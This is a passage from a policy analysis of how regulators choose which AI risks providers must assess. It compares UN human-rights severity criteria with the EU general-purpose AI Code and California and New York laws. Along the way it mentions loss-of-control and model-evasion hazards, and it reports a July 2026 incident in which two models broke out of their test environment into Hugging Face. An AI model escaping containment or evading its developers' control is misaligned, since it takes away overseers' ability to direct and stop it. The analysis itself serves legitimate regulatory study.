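Some people object to any ranking of human rights. The UN guide describes these rights as indivisible, interdependent and interrelated, and Backer quotes a statement of the doctrine from an article by Jan Essink, Alberto Quintavalla and Jeroen Temperman: since all rights are universal and indivisible, "a prioritization is not possible". On this view, a list that requires providers to assess the risk of physical attacks but lets them decide whether to assess discrimination places the right to life above the right to equality.

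The standard reply is that people use severity to rank harms, not rights, so a grave breach of privacy can come before a slight injury to health. Backer describes prioritisation as an alternative to balancing, since the company decides only which harm to deal with sooner, not whether one right outweighs another. He also observes that the doctrine of indivisibility does not appear in the Principles or their official commentary, although the UN guide and many readers assume it.

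This reply works well for a company deciding which harms to address first, but it is weaker for a regulator with a permanent list of what must be assessed. If harms to one right stay below the line year after year, the victims will take little comfort from knowing that the regulator ranked only the harms. A list that named rights, such as "life and health", would be even worse, because it would include minor injuries and exclude the gravest breaches of every other right. The objection is therefore a reason for a list of narrowly described harms, regular revision, and at least some attention to every right.

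Because human rights are interdependent, a regulator should rate a harm together with its foreseeable consequences. Shift gives the example of workers who cannot form a union and therefore cannot bargain for better pay. A company that treats their low wages as a separate problem will miss the cause. Similarly, if a model reveals a journalist's contacts, the leak may look like a moderate harm to privacy until someone uses it to find and kill a source. The OECD guidance on AI asks companies to consider, when they set priorities, that some risks enable others. The regulator still has to limit how far it follows the consequences, because almost any harm can lead to a death through a long enough chain of events.

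### Four designs

A regulator that accepts some version of the argument still has to choose a rule.

**A threshold on any one factor** would make assessment of a risk category mandatory if the harm is grave enough, widespread enough or permanent enough. This follows the UN guide, under which a single factor can make a harm severe, and it protects small groups. However, a threshold based only on the number of people affected would fill the list with minor flaws of popular models. Relying on user numbers could also miss grave harms from models with few users. Shift warns companies against a similar mistake, judging severity by "exposure indicators" such as spending or volume, because suppliers of a cheap, minor input may be the ones linked to forced labour. The simplest fix is to let scope make assessment mandatory only if the harm also reaches some minimum gravity.

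A regulator could rate each severity factor, combine the ratings into one score and make the highest-scoring categories mandatory. This would give it a single ranking, and it could make the mandatory list as long as its budget allows. But the ranking depends on the formula. For example, one harm might be rated 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 5 for irremediability, and another 3, 4 and 3. The first ranks higher if the regulator adds the ratings (11 to 10), but the second ranks higher if it multiplies them (36 to 25). Nothing in the Principles favours either method. The ratings also may not be comparable across different kinds of harm. Teixeira de Freitas notes that human rights and environmental work measure scope in different units, and finds no accepted way of ranking harms across such fields. A regulator comparing discrimination with damage to public security would face a similar difficulty.

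A regulator could require providers to screen every right lightly and assess the severe risks in depth. This is close to the EU directive's method. The OECD suggests that companies that cannot assess all their AI systems in depth complete a questionnaire for each new system, then carry out further due diligence on any that shows signs of high risk. This approach respects Principle 12 better than any fixed list, and it can pick up dangers the regulator did not foresee. But the provider does the screening, so the regulator has to trust the provider's judgement, which mandatory categories were meant to replace. Screening also depends on existing evidence. Shift warns companies not to take a lack of information as proof that no harm exists, because it may only mean that journalists and campaigners cannot work freely in a country.

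**A presumption that the provider can rebut.** The regulator publishes a list of risk categories it presumes to be severe. A provider must assess each one unless it publishes good reasons why the category does not apply to its model. A company whose model produces only music could explain in a page why it has not tested whether the model can help someone make nerve agents. globalNAPs, which collects governments' action plans on business and human rights, quotes a similar idea from Norway's plan, that the most important principle is for a company to explain the reasons for its priorities. Providers may copy each other's excuses, and the regulator may lack the staff to challenge them. Some reasons may also be unsafe to publish, such as those that describe how a safeguard works. Principle 21 allows for this by stating that a company's reporting should not endanger affected people or breach legitimate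 commercial confidentiality. The regulator would then need to see a confidential version of the reasons.

The designs give different results in awkward cases:

| Design | Grave harm to a few people | Minor harm to millions | Possible grave harm with little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on any factor | Mandatory | Mandatory, unless the rule sets a minimum gravity | Depends on the regulator's estimate |
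| Combined score | May be left out | Depends on the formula | Left out if unknowns score low |
| Light screening | Mandatory if the screening finds it | Usually left out | Often left out |
| Rebuttable presumption, if listed | Mandatory unless rebutted | Easy to rebut | Mandatory, since the provider has little to rebut it with |

The last column matters for new technology, where evidence is usually thin. Only the presumption makes the provider bear the consequences of missing evidence. But a presumption needs a list, which something else has to produce. A sensible combination would write the list using a threshold on any factor, with a minimum gravity, let providers rebut individual entries, and require light screening of all rights the list does not cover. This is more complicated than any of the four designs alone, and a small regulator might have to settle for the list and the rebuttals.

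### Who should draw the line

Companies often argue that they should decide which risks to assess. BusinessEurope's *Position Paper on CS3D Guidelines Consultation* (2026), from a European business federation, says that companies are well placed to decide how to comply with the due diligence directive based on their own operations and risk profiles. This argument has some merit, because a provider knows what its model can do months before anyone else. The OECD also expects each enterprise to identify its own priority risks.

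But a provider that decides which risks are severe also decides how much work it must do and what might delay its product. Teixeira de Freitas cites evidence that companies doing due diligence have given low priority to significant risks, and argues that legislation should settle whether and how they prioritise. This supports legal criteria and procedures, but does not go as far as a list of named risks. OECD Watch, a civil society network, comes closer to asking for such a list in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, where it expresses disappointment that the OECD's text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI".

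German legislators also made a mistake in their supply chain law. When companies prioritize risks from indirect suppliers, the law lets them weigh factors beyond severity and likelihood, such as their causal connection to a harm. It therefore does not require them to begin with the most significant risks. Teixeira de Freitas objects that causal connection should affect how a company responds to a harm, not whether the harm comes first. The legislators chose the wider criteria to keep the burden on companies proportionate, and AI regulators will face the same pressure.

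Affected people know things that companies and officials do not, especially how grave a harm feels and what it leads to. Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with them. Teixeira de Freitas compared European due diligence laws and proposals in 2024 and found that none dealt specifically with consultation about priorities. The EU directive has since partly filled that gap. According to Shift, Article 13 requires companies to consult stakeholders when they identify and prioritise harms.

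A general-purpose model could affect almost anyone, and the regulator cannot consult everyone. It can consult trade unions, disability organisations, refugee groups and national human rights institutions, as Principle 18 allows when direct consultation is impossible. But organised groups will be heard more than unorganised ones, so the regulator should not simply count submissions.

The three parties can divide these roles. Among the three, only the regulator has both public authority and a view across all providers, so it should set the threshold and publish the list. Providers should supply evidence about their models and may try to rebut an entry. Affected groups should be able to comment on a draft list and petition for a new category, and the regulator should have a duty to answer them. A group that has suffered a harm would then not have to persuade the company responsible that the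 harm deserves an assessment.

### How often to redraw it

Under Principle 18, companies should reassess regularly and when conditions around them change. The OECD advises companies to review their initial scoping regularly and after significant changes, such as a new AI system or a move into another country.

A regulator's list cannot change that often, because providers need time to develop tests and results are hard to compare from year to year if the categories keep changing. But models improve quickly, and a list that was reasonable two years ago may omit a harm that has since become common. One workable arrangement is a full review every year, with an emergency procedure for adding a category between reviews. A serious incident could trigger the procedure, and so could the discovery that several providers had independently selected the same unlisted risk in their screenings.

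Adding a category should be easier than removing one. If the regulator lists a risk unnecessarily, providers waste time and money on tests, but if it omits a severe risk, other people may suffer irreversible harm. But a list that is easy to lengthen and hard to shorten will keep growing until providers are back to assessing everything superficially. To limit this growth, each category could expire after, say, three years unless the regulator published evidence for renewing it. Expired categories would return to the provider's ordinary screening.

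## Lists built on hazards: the EU Code and US state laws

Some lawmakers and regulators have already decided which risks AI developers must assess, starting from dangerous events rather than harm to people's rights. The EU's Code has a fixed list of four hazards and a screening process for other risks. California and New York also list hazards, but they count a risk only if it could kill or injure enough people or destroy enough property.

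### Two routes in the Code

Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's Code gives providers two ways to identify systemic risks. One is an open screening that starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, including risks to fundamental rights. The provider decides which risks are systemic using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 and the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3. The other way is a fixed list of four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4.

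The open search is broad. Besides discrimination and privacy, signatories must draw on examples that include major accidents, environmental damage, non-human welfare, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In compiling the list, they must also consider incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's panel of independent scientific experts. The AI Office can therefore influence the search without changing the Code. If it sent signatories evidence that models were exposing people in hiding, they would have to consider it, but they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

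Appendix 1.4 describes each specified risk by what a model might do or enable:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** risks come from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to acquire or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
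- **Harmful manipulation** means enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

None of these descriptions sets a minimum number of victims or a minimum level of harm to each. The description of harmful manipulation comes closest to the language of rights, because it mentions fundamental rights and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. But it covers only manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it can exclude a severe harm. If a chatbot persuades one isolated teenager to harm himself, the harm is grave and perhaps permanent, but it falls outside the description. The provider would probably have to identify this risk through the open search, as a risk to public mental health.

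### What makes a risk systemic

Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics of systemic risks into essential and contributing ones. The three essential characteristics repeat the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

If employers across Europe use products built on a biased model to sort job applications, the impact on the market is probably significant, and the bias can spread into many products. But weaker models can discriminate too, so the provider may conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Because all three characteristics are "essential", failing one is presumably enough to exclude the risk.

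The six contributing characteristics are that a risk

- increases with the model's capabilities, or emerges at the frontier;
- increases with the model's reach;
- can materialise quickly;
- can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- is difficult or impossible to reverse; and
- allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not specify how many of these characteristics a risk needs or how much each counts. They inform the provider's judgement, but it is not clear that they can make up for a missing essential characteristic. If a risk could spread fast, set off other risks and do permanent damage, a provider could still screen it out because older models also pose it.

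Severity has a small role at this stage. Under one of the Code's recitals, if the meaning of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories should interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A civil society group could cite this recital to argue that a provider had read "specific to" too narrowly. But the recital guides interpretation only where the text is unclear, so a provider that finds the text clear does not need to apply it.

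### Degrees of obligation

A provider must consider risks to fundamental rights, but it needs to analyse in depth only those it identifies as systemic. Even with those, it has more freedom than with a specified risk.

Measure 4.1 requires capability tiers only for the specified risks, which gives providers more freedom with other risks. For biological weapons, a provider might set one tier for models that can help a novice find published information, and a higher tier for models that can guide a novice through work that now requires a trained biologist.

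Whether a provider uses tiers for a risk also affects its other duties. For each risk with tiers, its written framework must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If a provider judges discrimination by some other criterion, it does not have to make that forecast, and the AI Office gets less warning of future problems.

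The exception is still reasonable. The Code classes "discriminatory bias" as a propensity (a tendency of the model) rather than a capability. A more capable model may be more or less biased than its predecessor, so capability tiers would be a poor measure of the danger. A provider could instead set a maximum difference between the error rates for two groups of job applicants.

The stricter form for specified risks does not guarantee a strict standard either. Providers set the tiers and must justify them, usually in their own safety frameworks. For biological weapons, the Code requires a provider to have a tier that its model has not reached, but it does not specify how dangerous a model at that tier may be.

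Rights not listed among the examples for the open search, such as the right to a fair trial, are in a slightly weaker position than non-discrimination or privacy. They fall under "fundamental rights", but the provider has to think of them itself.

### How the characteristics compare with severity

Some of the Code's characteristics resemble the three factors of severity in the Guiding Principles, but the resemblance is only partial.

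| Severity factor | Nearest characteristic in Appendix 1.2 | Status in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: how grave the harm is for those who suffer it | No real match; "significant impact" is the closest | Essential | Concerns the impact on the EU market, not what each victim loses |
| Scope: how many people the harm affects | Risk increases with the model's reach | Contributing | Concerns how widely the model spreads, not the number of victims |
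| Irremediability: how far victims cannot be restored | Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Requires persistent changes that are extraordinarily hard to repair |
| None | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Concerns the cause of the harm, not its effect on people |

Reach and scope often rise together, since a flaw in a popular model can hurt more people, but they can also differ greatly. A model with 200 users could help one of them release a virus that infects millions. The harm could also be limited to one person, such as a witness whose address is revealed by a model with 200 million users. The essential requirement that an impact can spread "at scale across the value chain" also partly resembles scope, but it too describes a path from the model through products, not how many people are harmed.

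Of the severity criteria, irremediability has the closest counterpart in the EU Code. The UN guide counts any limit on restoring a person to an equivalent situation, whereas the Code refers to persistent changes that are permanent or take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". If a model reveals a woman's new address to a violent former husband, she may have to leave her job, move again and live in fear for years. Much of the harm is irremediable for her, but it is less clear that a provider would recognise harm to one person as the kind of persistent change the Code describes.

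Nothing in Appendix 1.2 matches scale. Many small losses can add up to a "significant impact" on a market without any one person suffering gravely. "Asymmetric impact" concerns how few people or events it takes to cause harm, not how badly the victims suffer. The Code comes nearest to combining gravity and permanence in a rights criterion in Appendix 1.3, which mentions capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". But Appendix 1.3 describes possible sources of risk, and a provider that finds such a source can still conclude that the resulting risk is not systemic.

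Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate severity only for risks it has already identified as systemic, so a high severity cannot bring back a risk that the provider has screened out.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents don't measure scale either. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. Serious harm to health, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment all have a deadline of 15 days. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) therefore has a shorter deadline than a death. This order makes sense if the aim is to stop incidents from spreading, but it would be a strange way to rank harm to people.

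### How discrimination left the main list

The fixed list was longer in earlier drafts. The independent chairs published three drafts before the final Code, and the first two included large-scale discrimination on the main list.

| Version | Main list | Place of discrimination | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | Main list | Signatories "may identify" more |
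| Second draft, December 2024 | Five risks | Main list | Signatories must consider a second list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four risks | Second list | Providers may choose to assess more |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four risks | Example for the open search | Providers must search and decide which are systemic |

Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would have treated six risks as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies". The draft mentioned privacy only in a sentence on further risks that signatories might identify, and its chairs asked for advice on how to treat sexual abuse material and intimate images.

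The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved automated AI research into the category of losing human oversight, which reduced the list to five. It kept discrimination but defined it more precisely, as tendencies in a model that cause large-scale illegal discrimination, for example through high-stakes automated decisions or through the many products that inherit the model's bias. The definition excluded intentional misuse. The draft put privacy, surveillance and intimate images on a separate list of additional risks that signatories would have to consider.

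The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the main list to four selected risks and moved discrimination to "other types of risks for potential consideration". The chairs explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws were better suited to some of the serious risks they had removed. Within days, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that Recital 110 of the AI Act explicitly mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

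The removal therefore happened between 19 December 2024, the European Commission's date for the second draft, and mid-March 2025. *Human rights are universal not optional*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, traces the Code's two tiers to the first draft and objects that the second tier later changed from "additional" to "optional". That dating is right in substance, since the first draft already separated risks that signatories would treat as systemic from risks they might add. But the second tier became a separate list only in December, and discrimination did not move into it until March.

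The final text partly reversed the weakening of the second tier. The European Commission's March draft had referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The July text required providers to carry out an open-ended search for other risks and to draw on given examples. Discrimination did not return to the main list, but providers now had to consider it.

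The chairs also changed the criteria for choosing risks. The first draft listed a "probability-severity ratio" among the attributes of a risk, so that a provider could distinguish a frequent minor harm from a rare disaster. It did not mention reversibility. The European Commission's second draft dropped the ratio and added irreversibility to the considerations that the chairs had used to write the main list. It also included three practical ones: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so.

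The third draft removed the practical considerations but kept irreversibility in a single list with "specific to advanced capabilities" and "significant impact". The chairs separated essential from contributing characteristics only in the final text, where they classed irreversibility as contributing. Over eight months, the link to advanced capabilities became a requirement for selecting a risk, while irreversibility remained one of several considerations.

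### Casualty and damage thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities.

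A catastrophic risk must meet two conditions. The first concerns the size of the harm: a model must foreseeably and materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The second concerns the hazard. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
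- a cyber-attack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or other conduct of that kind that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act adopts California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 these thresholds are in force only in California.

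The state laws use severity criteria more openly than the Code does, but they don't use all of them. The casualty threshold combines scale (death or serious injury) with scope (more than 50 people). Irremediability has no separate role. A death is permanent, but $1 billion of damage to insured warehouses can qualify even if the owners get all their money back.

Under the UN guide, by contrast, one factor can be enough to make a harm severe. A model that contributes to one wrongful death has contributed to a severe harm under the guide, but not to a catastrophe under California law. California's threshold of 50 determines which risks a developer must plan for. Developers must still report certain incidents below that threshold to the state, including a loss of control that kills or injures even one person.

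The single-incident requirement also excludes harms that build up over time. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medical advice that kills one user a week. After a year, 52 people have died, but no incident has killed more than one. Even if all 52 had died on the same day, bad medical advice would not obviously fit any of the listed hazards.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover discrimination in jobs or housing, loss of privacy, censorship, wrongful imprisonment or the production of sexual images of real people, however many people suffer. If a biased model caused banks to refuse loans to a million people because of their ethnic origin, the harm would fall outside the definition because it would not involve deaths, serious injuries or property losses from a listed hazard. Other state and federal laws prohibit some of this conduct, but SB 53 does not require developers to assess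 it as a catastrophic risk.

A numerical threshold makes clear what lawmakers mean by "catastrophic", whereas "significant impact" in the Code is open to interpretation. Its apparent arbitrariness also seldom affects which hazards a developer assesses, because a developer rarely has reason to believe that its model could help someone kill 40 people with a nerve agent but not 60. The choice of hazards and the restriction to death, injury and property exclude far more risks than setting the threshold at 100 victims instead of 50.

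The two approaches therefore have different weaknesses. Under the Code, a provider must consider discrimination and privacy before setting them aside, and be ready to explain its reasoning. California's definition gives a developer no reason to consider either. But it does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced models, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that an older model could have caused the same disaster.

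### The Code's status in December 2026

The Code's mandatory categories bind only companies that have signed it. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. Meta declined, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. A September 2026 version of the European Commission's signatory page lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the page, xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which contains the rules on systemic risk. The Commission updates the page as it confirms signatures, so the lower number does not show that companies have withdrawn.

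A company that has not signed the Code must still assess systemic risks under the AI Act. The Act does not contain the Code's list of four risks, so the company must persuade the AI Office that its choice of risks is adequate without relying on the Code. It could in principle assess discrimination in depth and explain why cyber offence does not apply to its model.

On 24 August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office used them to send its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The answers could show how signatories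 screen rights risks.

People outside the companies can also report problems to the regulator. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on models, and disclosures by whistleblowers. Someone harmed by a biased model could use the public channel. But the complaint has to concern a suspected breach of the law, and a provider that considered the risk of discrimination in good faith and screened it out may not have committed one.

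The regulator can learn late even about dangers close to those on the mandatory list. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment, as 高 reported. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

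Lawmakers have responded to one group of rights harms with a ban instead of a mandatory assessment. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The chairs asked in their first draft how to treat such content, and the final Code still includes it only as an example for the open search. The ban applies to AI systems, so it does not make these harms a fifth specified risk for model providers.

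The four-item list appears unchanged since July 2025. As late as 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a detailed interpretation of the Code's original Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk within companies. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027. Because the Code is voluntary, companies would also have to accept the addition of discrimination to the list. Under the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update. A company that objected to a fifth mandatory category could refuse and try to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

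## Whether a mandatory risk must come from frontier capabilities

The Guiding Principles and the Code differ most over whether the cause of a harm matters. Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends only on what happens to people, whereas the Code also filters risks by their link to high-impact capabilities. If a biased model and a model that helps attackers in a new way caused equally severe harm, only the second model's risk would clearly pass this filter.

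Most of the public argument about the filter took place in March 2025, after the Code's third draft removed discrimination from the main list.

### The case for the filter

The simplest argument for limiting mandatory risks to those that come from frontier capabilities is that the law requires it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk begins with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". In the statement published with the European Commission's final Code, the chairs called this the "core component" of the definition. They also asked the Commission to say publicly that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission still describes systemic risk in these terms in its questions and answers on the Code, updated in July 2026, and adds that the Code creates no duties beyond the Act. Because the Code is voluntary and exists to help companies comply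 with the Act, it can't widen the Act's definitions.

The filter also suits rules that bind only a few companies. If only three models can help someone design a pathogen, testing those three covers nearly all of the danger. Testing three models achieves much less against racist abuse if fifty models can write it, because anyone who wants it can use one of the others.

A third argument is that the list should include only risks that providers can assess in the model itself. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, asked the drafters for this limit. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal economics ministry on 8 April 2025, as recorded in Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.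 The argument has some force. If a model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it can probably do so in many products. Whether it treats job applicants fairly, however, depends partly on what the employer asks it to do with their CVs.

In its paper, Microsoft took this argument further than the drafters did and asked them to remove harmful manipulation from the list too. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends on context, is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and already falls under a ban in Article 5 of the AI Act. The drafters kept manipulation on the list, so they evidently did not think that dependence on context or the existence of another law was enough to disqualify a risk.

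The chairs nevertheless relied on other laws when they removed discrimination from the mandatory risks. In the European Commission's third draft, they named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers the largest digital "gatekeepers". The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, had made a general version of this argument in the consultation before the first draft, warning that duplicate duties would discourage companies from entering or growing in the EU market.

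### The objections of March 2025

CDT published its analysis on 18 March. A week later, the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). The signatories were seven current and former members of the European Parliament from four political groups, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. Civil society groups and individual experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, then sent their own letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning*. On 28 March, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, Laura Caroli and David Evan Harris published a commentary in Tech Policy Press.

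These four opinions were not independent. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the civil society letter, and Harris signed it too. Caroli had worked for ten years for Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter.

Benifei and colleagues argued that the drafters had confused which models fall under the systemic-risk duties with which risks the providers of those models must assess. The Act selects the models mainly by capability, but the risks their providers must assess include risks to fundamental rights. Making assessment of those risks voluntary, they wrote, "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

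The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they intended, but it quotes the later parts of the definition and omits the opening words, which are the ones in dispute. A court would normally start from the text the legislature adopted, not from a letter some of the negotiators wrote a year later.

The commentary in Tech Policy Press contains a better legal argument, although it presents the argument as a practical worry. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because of how many businesses and people use it. The commentary gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which says the model was below the Act's compute threshold. If the Commission had designated R1 because millions of Europeans were using it, the filter would have let DeepSeek decline to assess discrimination or disinformation, because these were not specific to frontier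 capabilities. It is hard to see why lawmakers would let the Commission designate a model for its reach and then exempt the provider from assessing the harms that come from that reach.

A defender of the filter can reply that user numbers are only evidence that a model has an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, and that the definition still applies after designation. Each reading still leaves part of the text with little purpose, which is designation by reach under the filter and the words "specific to" under the negotiators' reading.

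The critics also cited Recital 110 because it mentions discrimination and privacy. According to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, lawmakers took this recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. Both sides can use this origin, since it shows that lawmakers had discrimination in mind but borrowed a list that was not written to fit the Act's definition. In EU law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

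CDT also cited other parts of the Act in support, including the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights laws as serious incidents and the Commission's power to write its own technical rules if industry standards neglect those rights. CDT found it perplexing that neglecting rights could be a reason to reject a standard but not the Code. These provisions show that rights matter throughout the Act, but not that every risk to them is systemic.

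The argument from reach also weakens the claim that testing a few providers does little good. That claim works for deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, but it works poorly for accidental harm. An employer that wants to sort CVs usually isn't looking for a biased model and will probably buy a popular one. If five models have most of the market, testing those five would cover most of the applicants whose CVs are sorted this way.

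Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weakening of the Code, and the civil society letter expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to attract company signatures. Neither gave direct evidence, and the legal arguments do not depend on whether these suspicions are correct.

### Three readings of "specific"

The dispute depends partly on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to advanced capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three possible readings, which give different results for the same risks:

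| Reading | Test | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of risk is specific | Do only the most advanced models pose this type of risk? | Excluded if older models give any help | Excluded |
| The level of risk is specific | Is the risk significantly higher in the most advanced models? | Included if they help attackers much more | Depends on the evidence |
| The capability is present | Does the risk come from something the most advanced models can do, even if others can too? | Included | Included |

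The first reading is too strict. It would remove much of the Code's own list, because older models can also give some help to hackers and propagandists. The third would include almost everything, since even weak models can produce text. Hacker and colleagues, who criticize the filter, would prefer a more open formulation than the second reading, but they concede that the second is correct because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power.

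But under the second reading, a provider also can't dismiss discrimination merely because older models discriminate too. It has to compare the *level* of risk in its model with the level in less advanced ones. A provider that skips this comparison applies the first reading to discrimination and the second to cyber-attacks.

Even on the second reading, the filter can exclude severe harms. Image models well behind the frontier can make sexual pictures of real people, and the victims suffer just as much as they would if a frontier model had made the pictures. An advanced model that is no worse in this respect adds no frontier-specific risk. Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target" problem. When better models appear, an older model may stop counting as one of the most advanced, even though the same people use it for the same purposes and it is as dangerous as before.

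They propose to separate the two questions much as the negotiators did, but by amending the Act. Capability would help decide which providers must assess risks, and other criteria would decide which risks they assess. Lawmakers could then limit the duties to certain providers for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or making enforcement easier, without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

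Hacker and colleagues would judge a risk by the scale and scope of the damage, whether it harms society collectively, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread through connected systems. These criteria overlap with the UN's three factors but would not produce the same list of risks. For example, ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, and Hacker and colleagues say that such a case may not be systemic if it remains exceptional. A regulator that replaced the frontier-capabilities filter with their criteria would therefore still miss some grave harms to a few people, which the UN guide counts as severe.

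### Whether other laws fill the gap

The claim that other laws cover discrimination and privacy is partly true, but the coverage differs a great deal between laws.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to products, not to models. For uses such as CV sorting, they require risk management that covers fundamental rights. CDT identified several gaps in these rules. A product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk. For example, a general chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men would probably fall outside the listed uses. The separate duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies only to public authorities and some private companies. The duty to examine training data for bias applies to the model's provider only if it also provides the high-risk product.

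CDT also argued that the product's risk management won't capture risks that stem from the model, because it covers only risks that someone can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information. This goes too far, since a company that finds bias in a CV-sorting tool can often add checks, limit what the tool does or buy a different model. But it needs to find the bias first, and under the draft Code it would get little information about how the provider had trained the model or looked for bias. The chairs' main substitute for a model-level assessment also won't be in force until December 2027.

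**Data protection law** does better, at least for privacy. The GDPR can apply directly to a model's provider, which must then limit its use of personal data and, where the risk is high, assess the impact in advance. The commentary in Tech Policy Press cites investigations connected with DeepSeek, opened by several European data protection authorities, as evidence of danger. These investigations also show that privacy regulators can act without the Code.

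However, it was still unclear in March 2025 how far the GDPR applied to models. CDT explained that, under an opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, whether a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the law, must be assessed case by case. The opinion also gave a non-exhaustive list of possible safeguards. Moreover, the GDPR covers only personal data. A model may have memorised nothing about any living person and still mark down women's CVs. An employer using the model must handle applicants' data lawfully, but that does not oblige the model's provider to test for bias before release.

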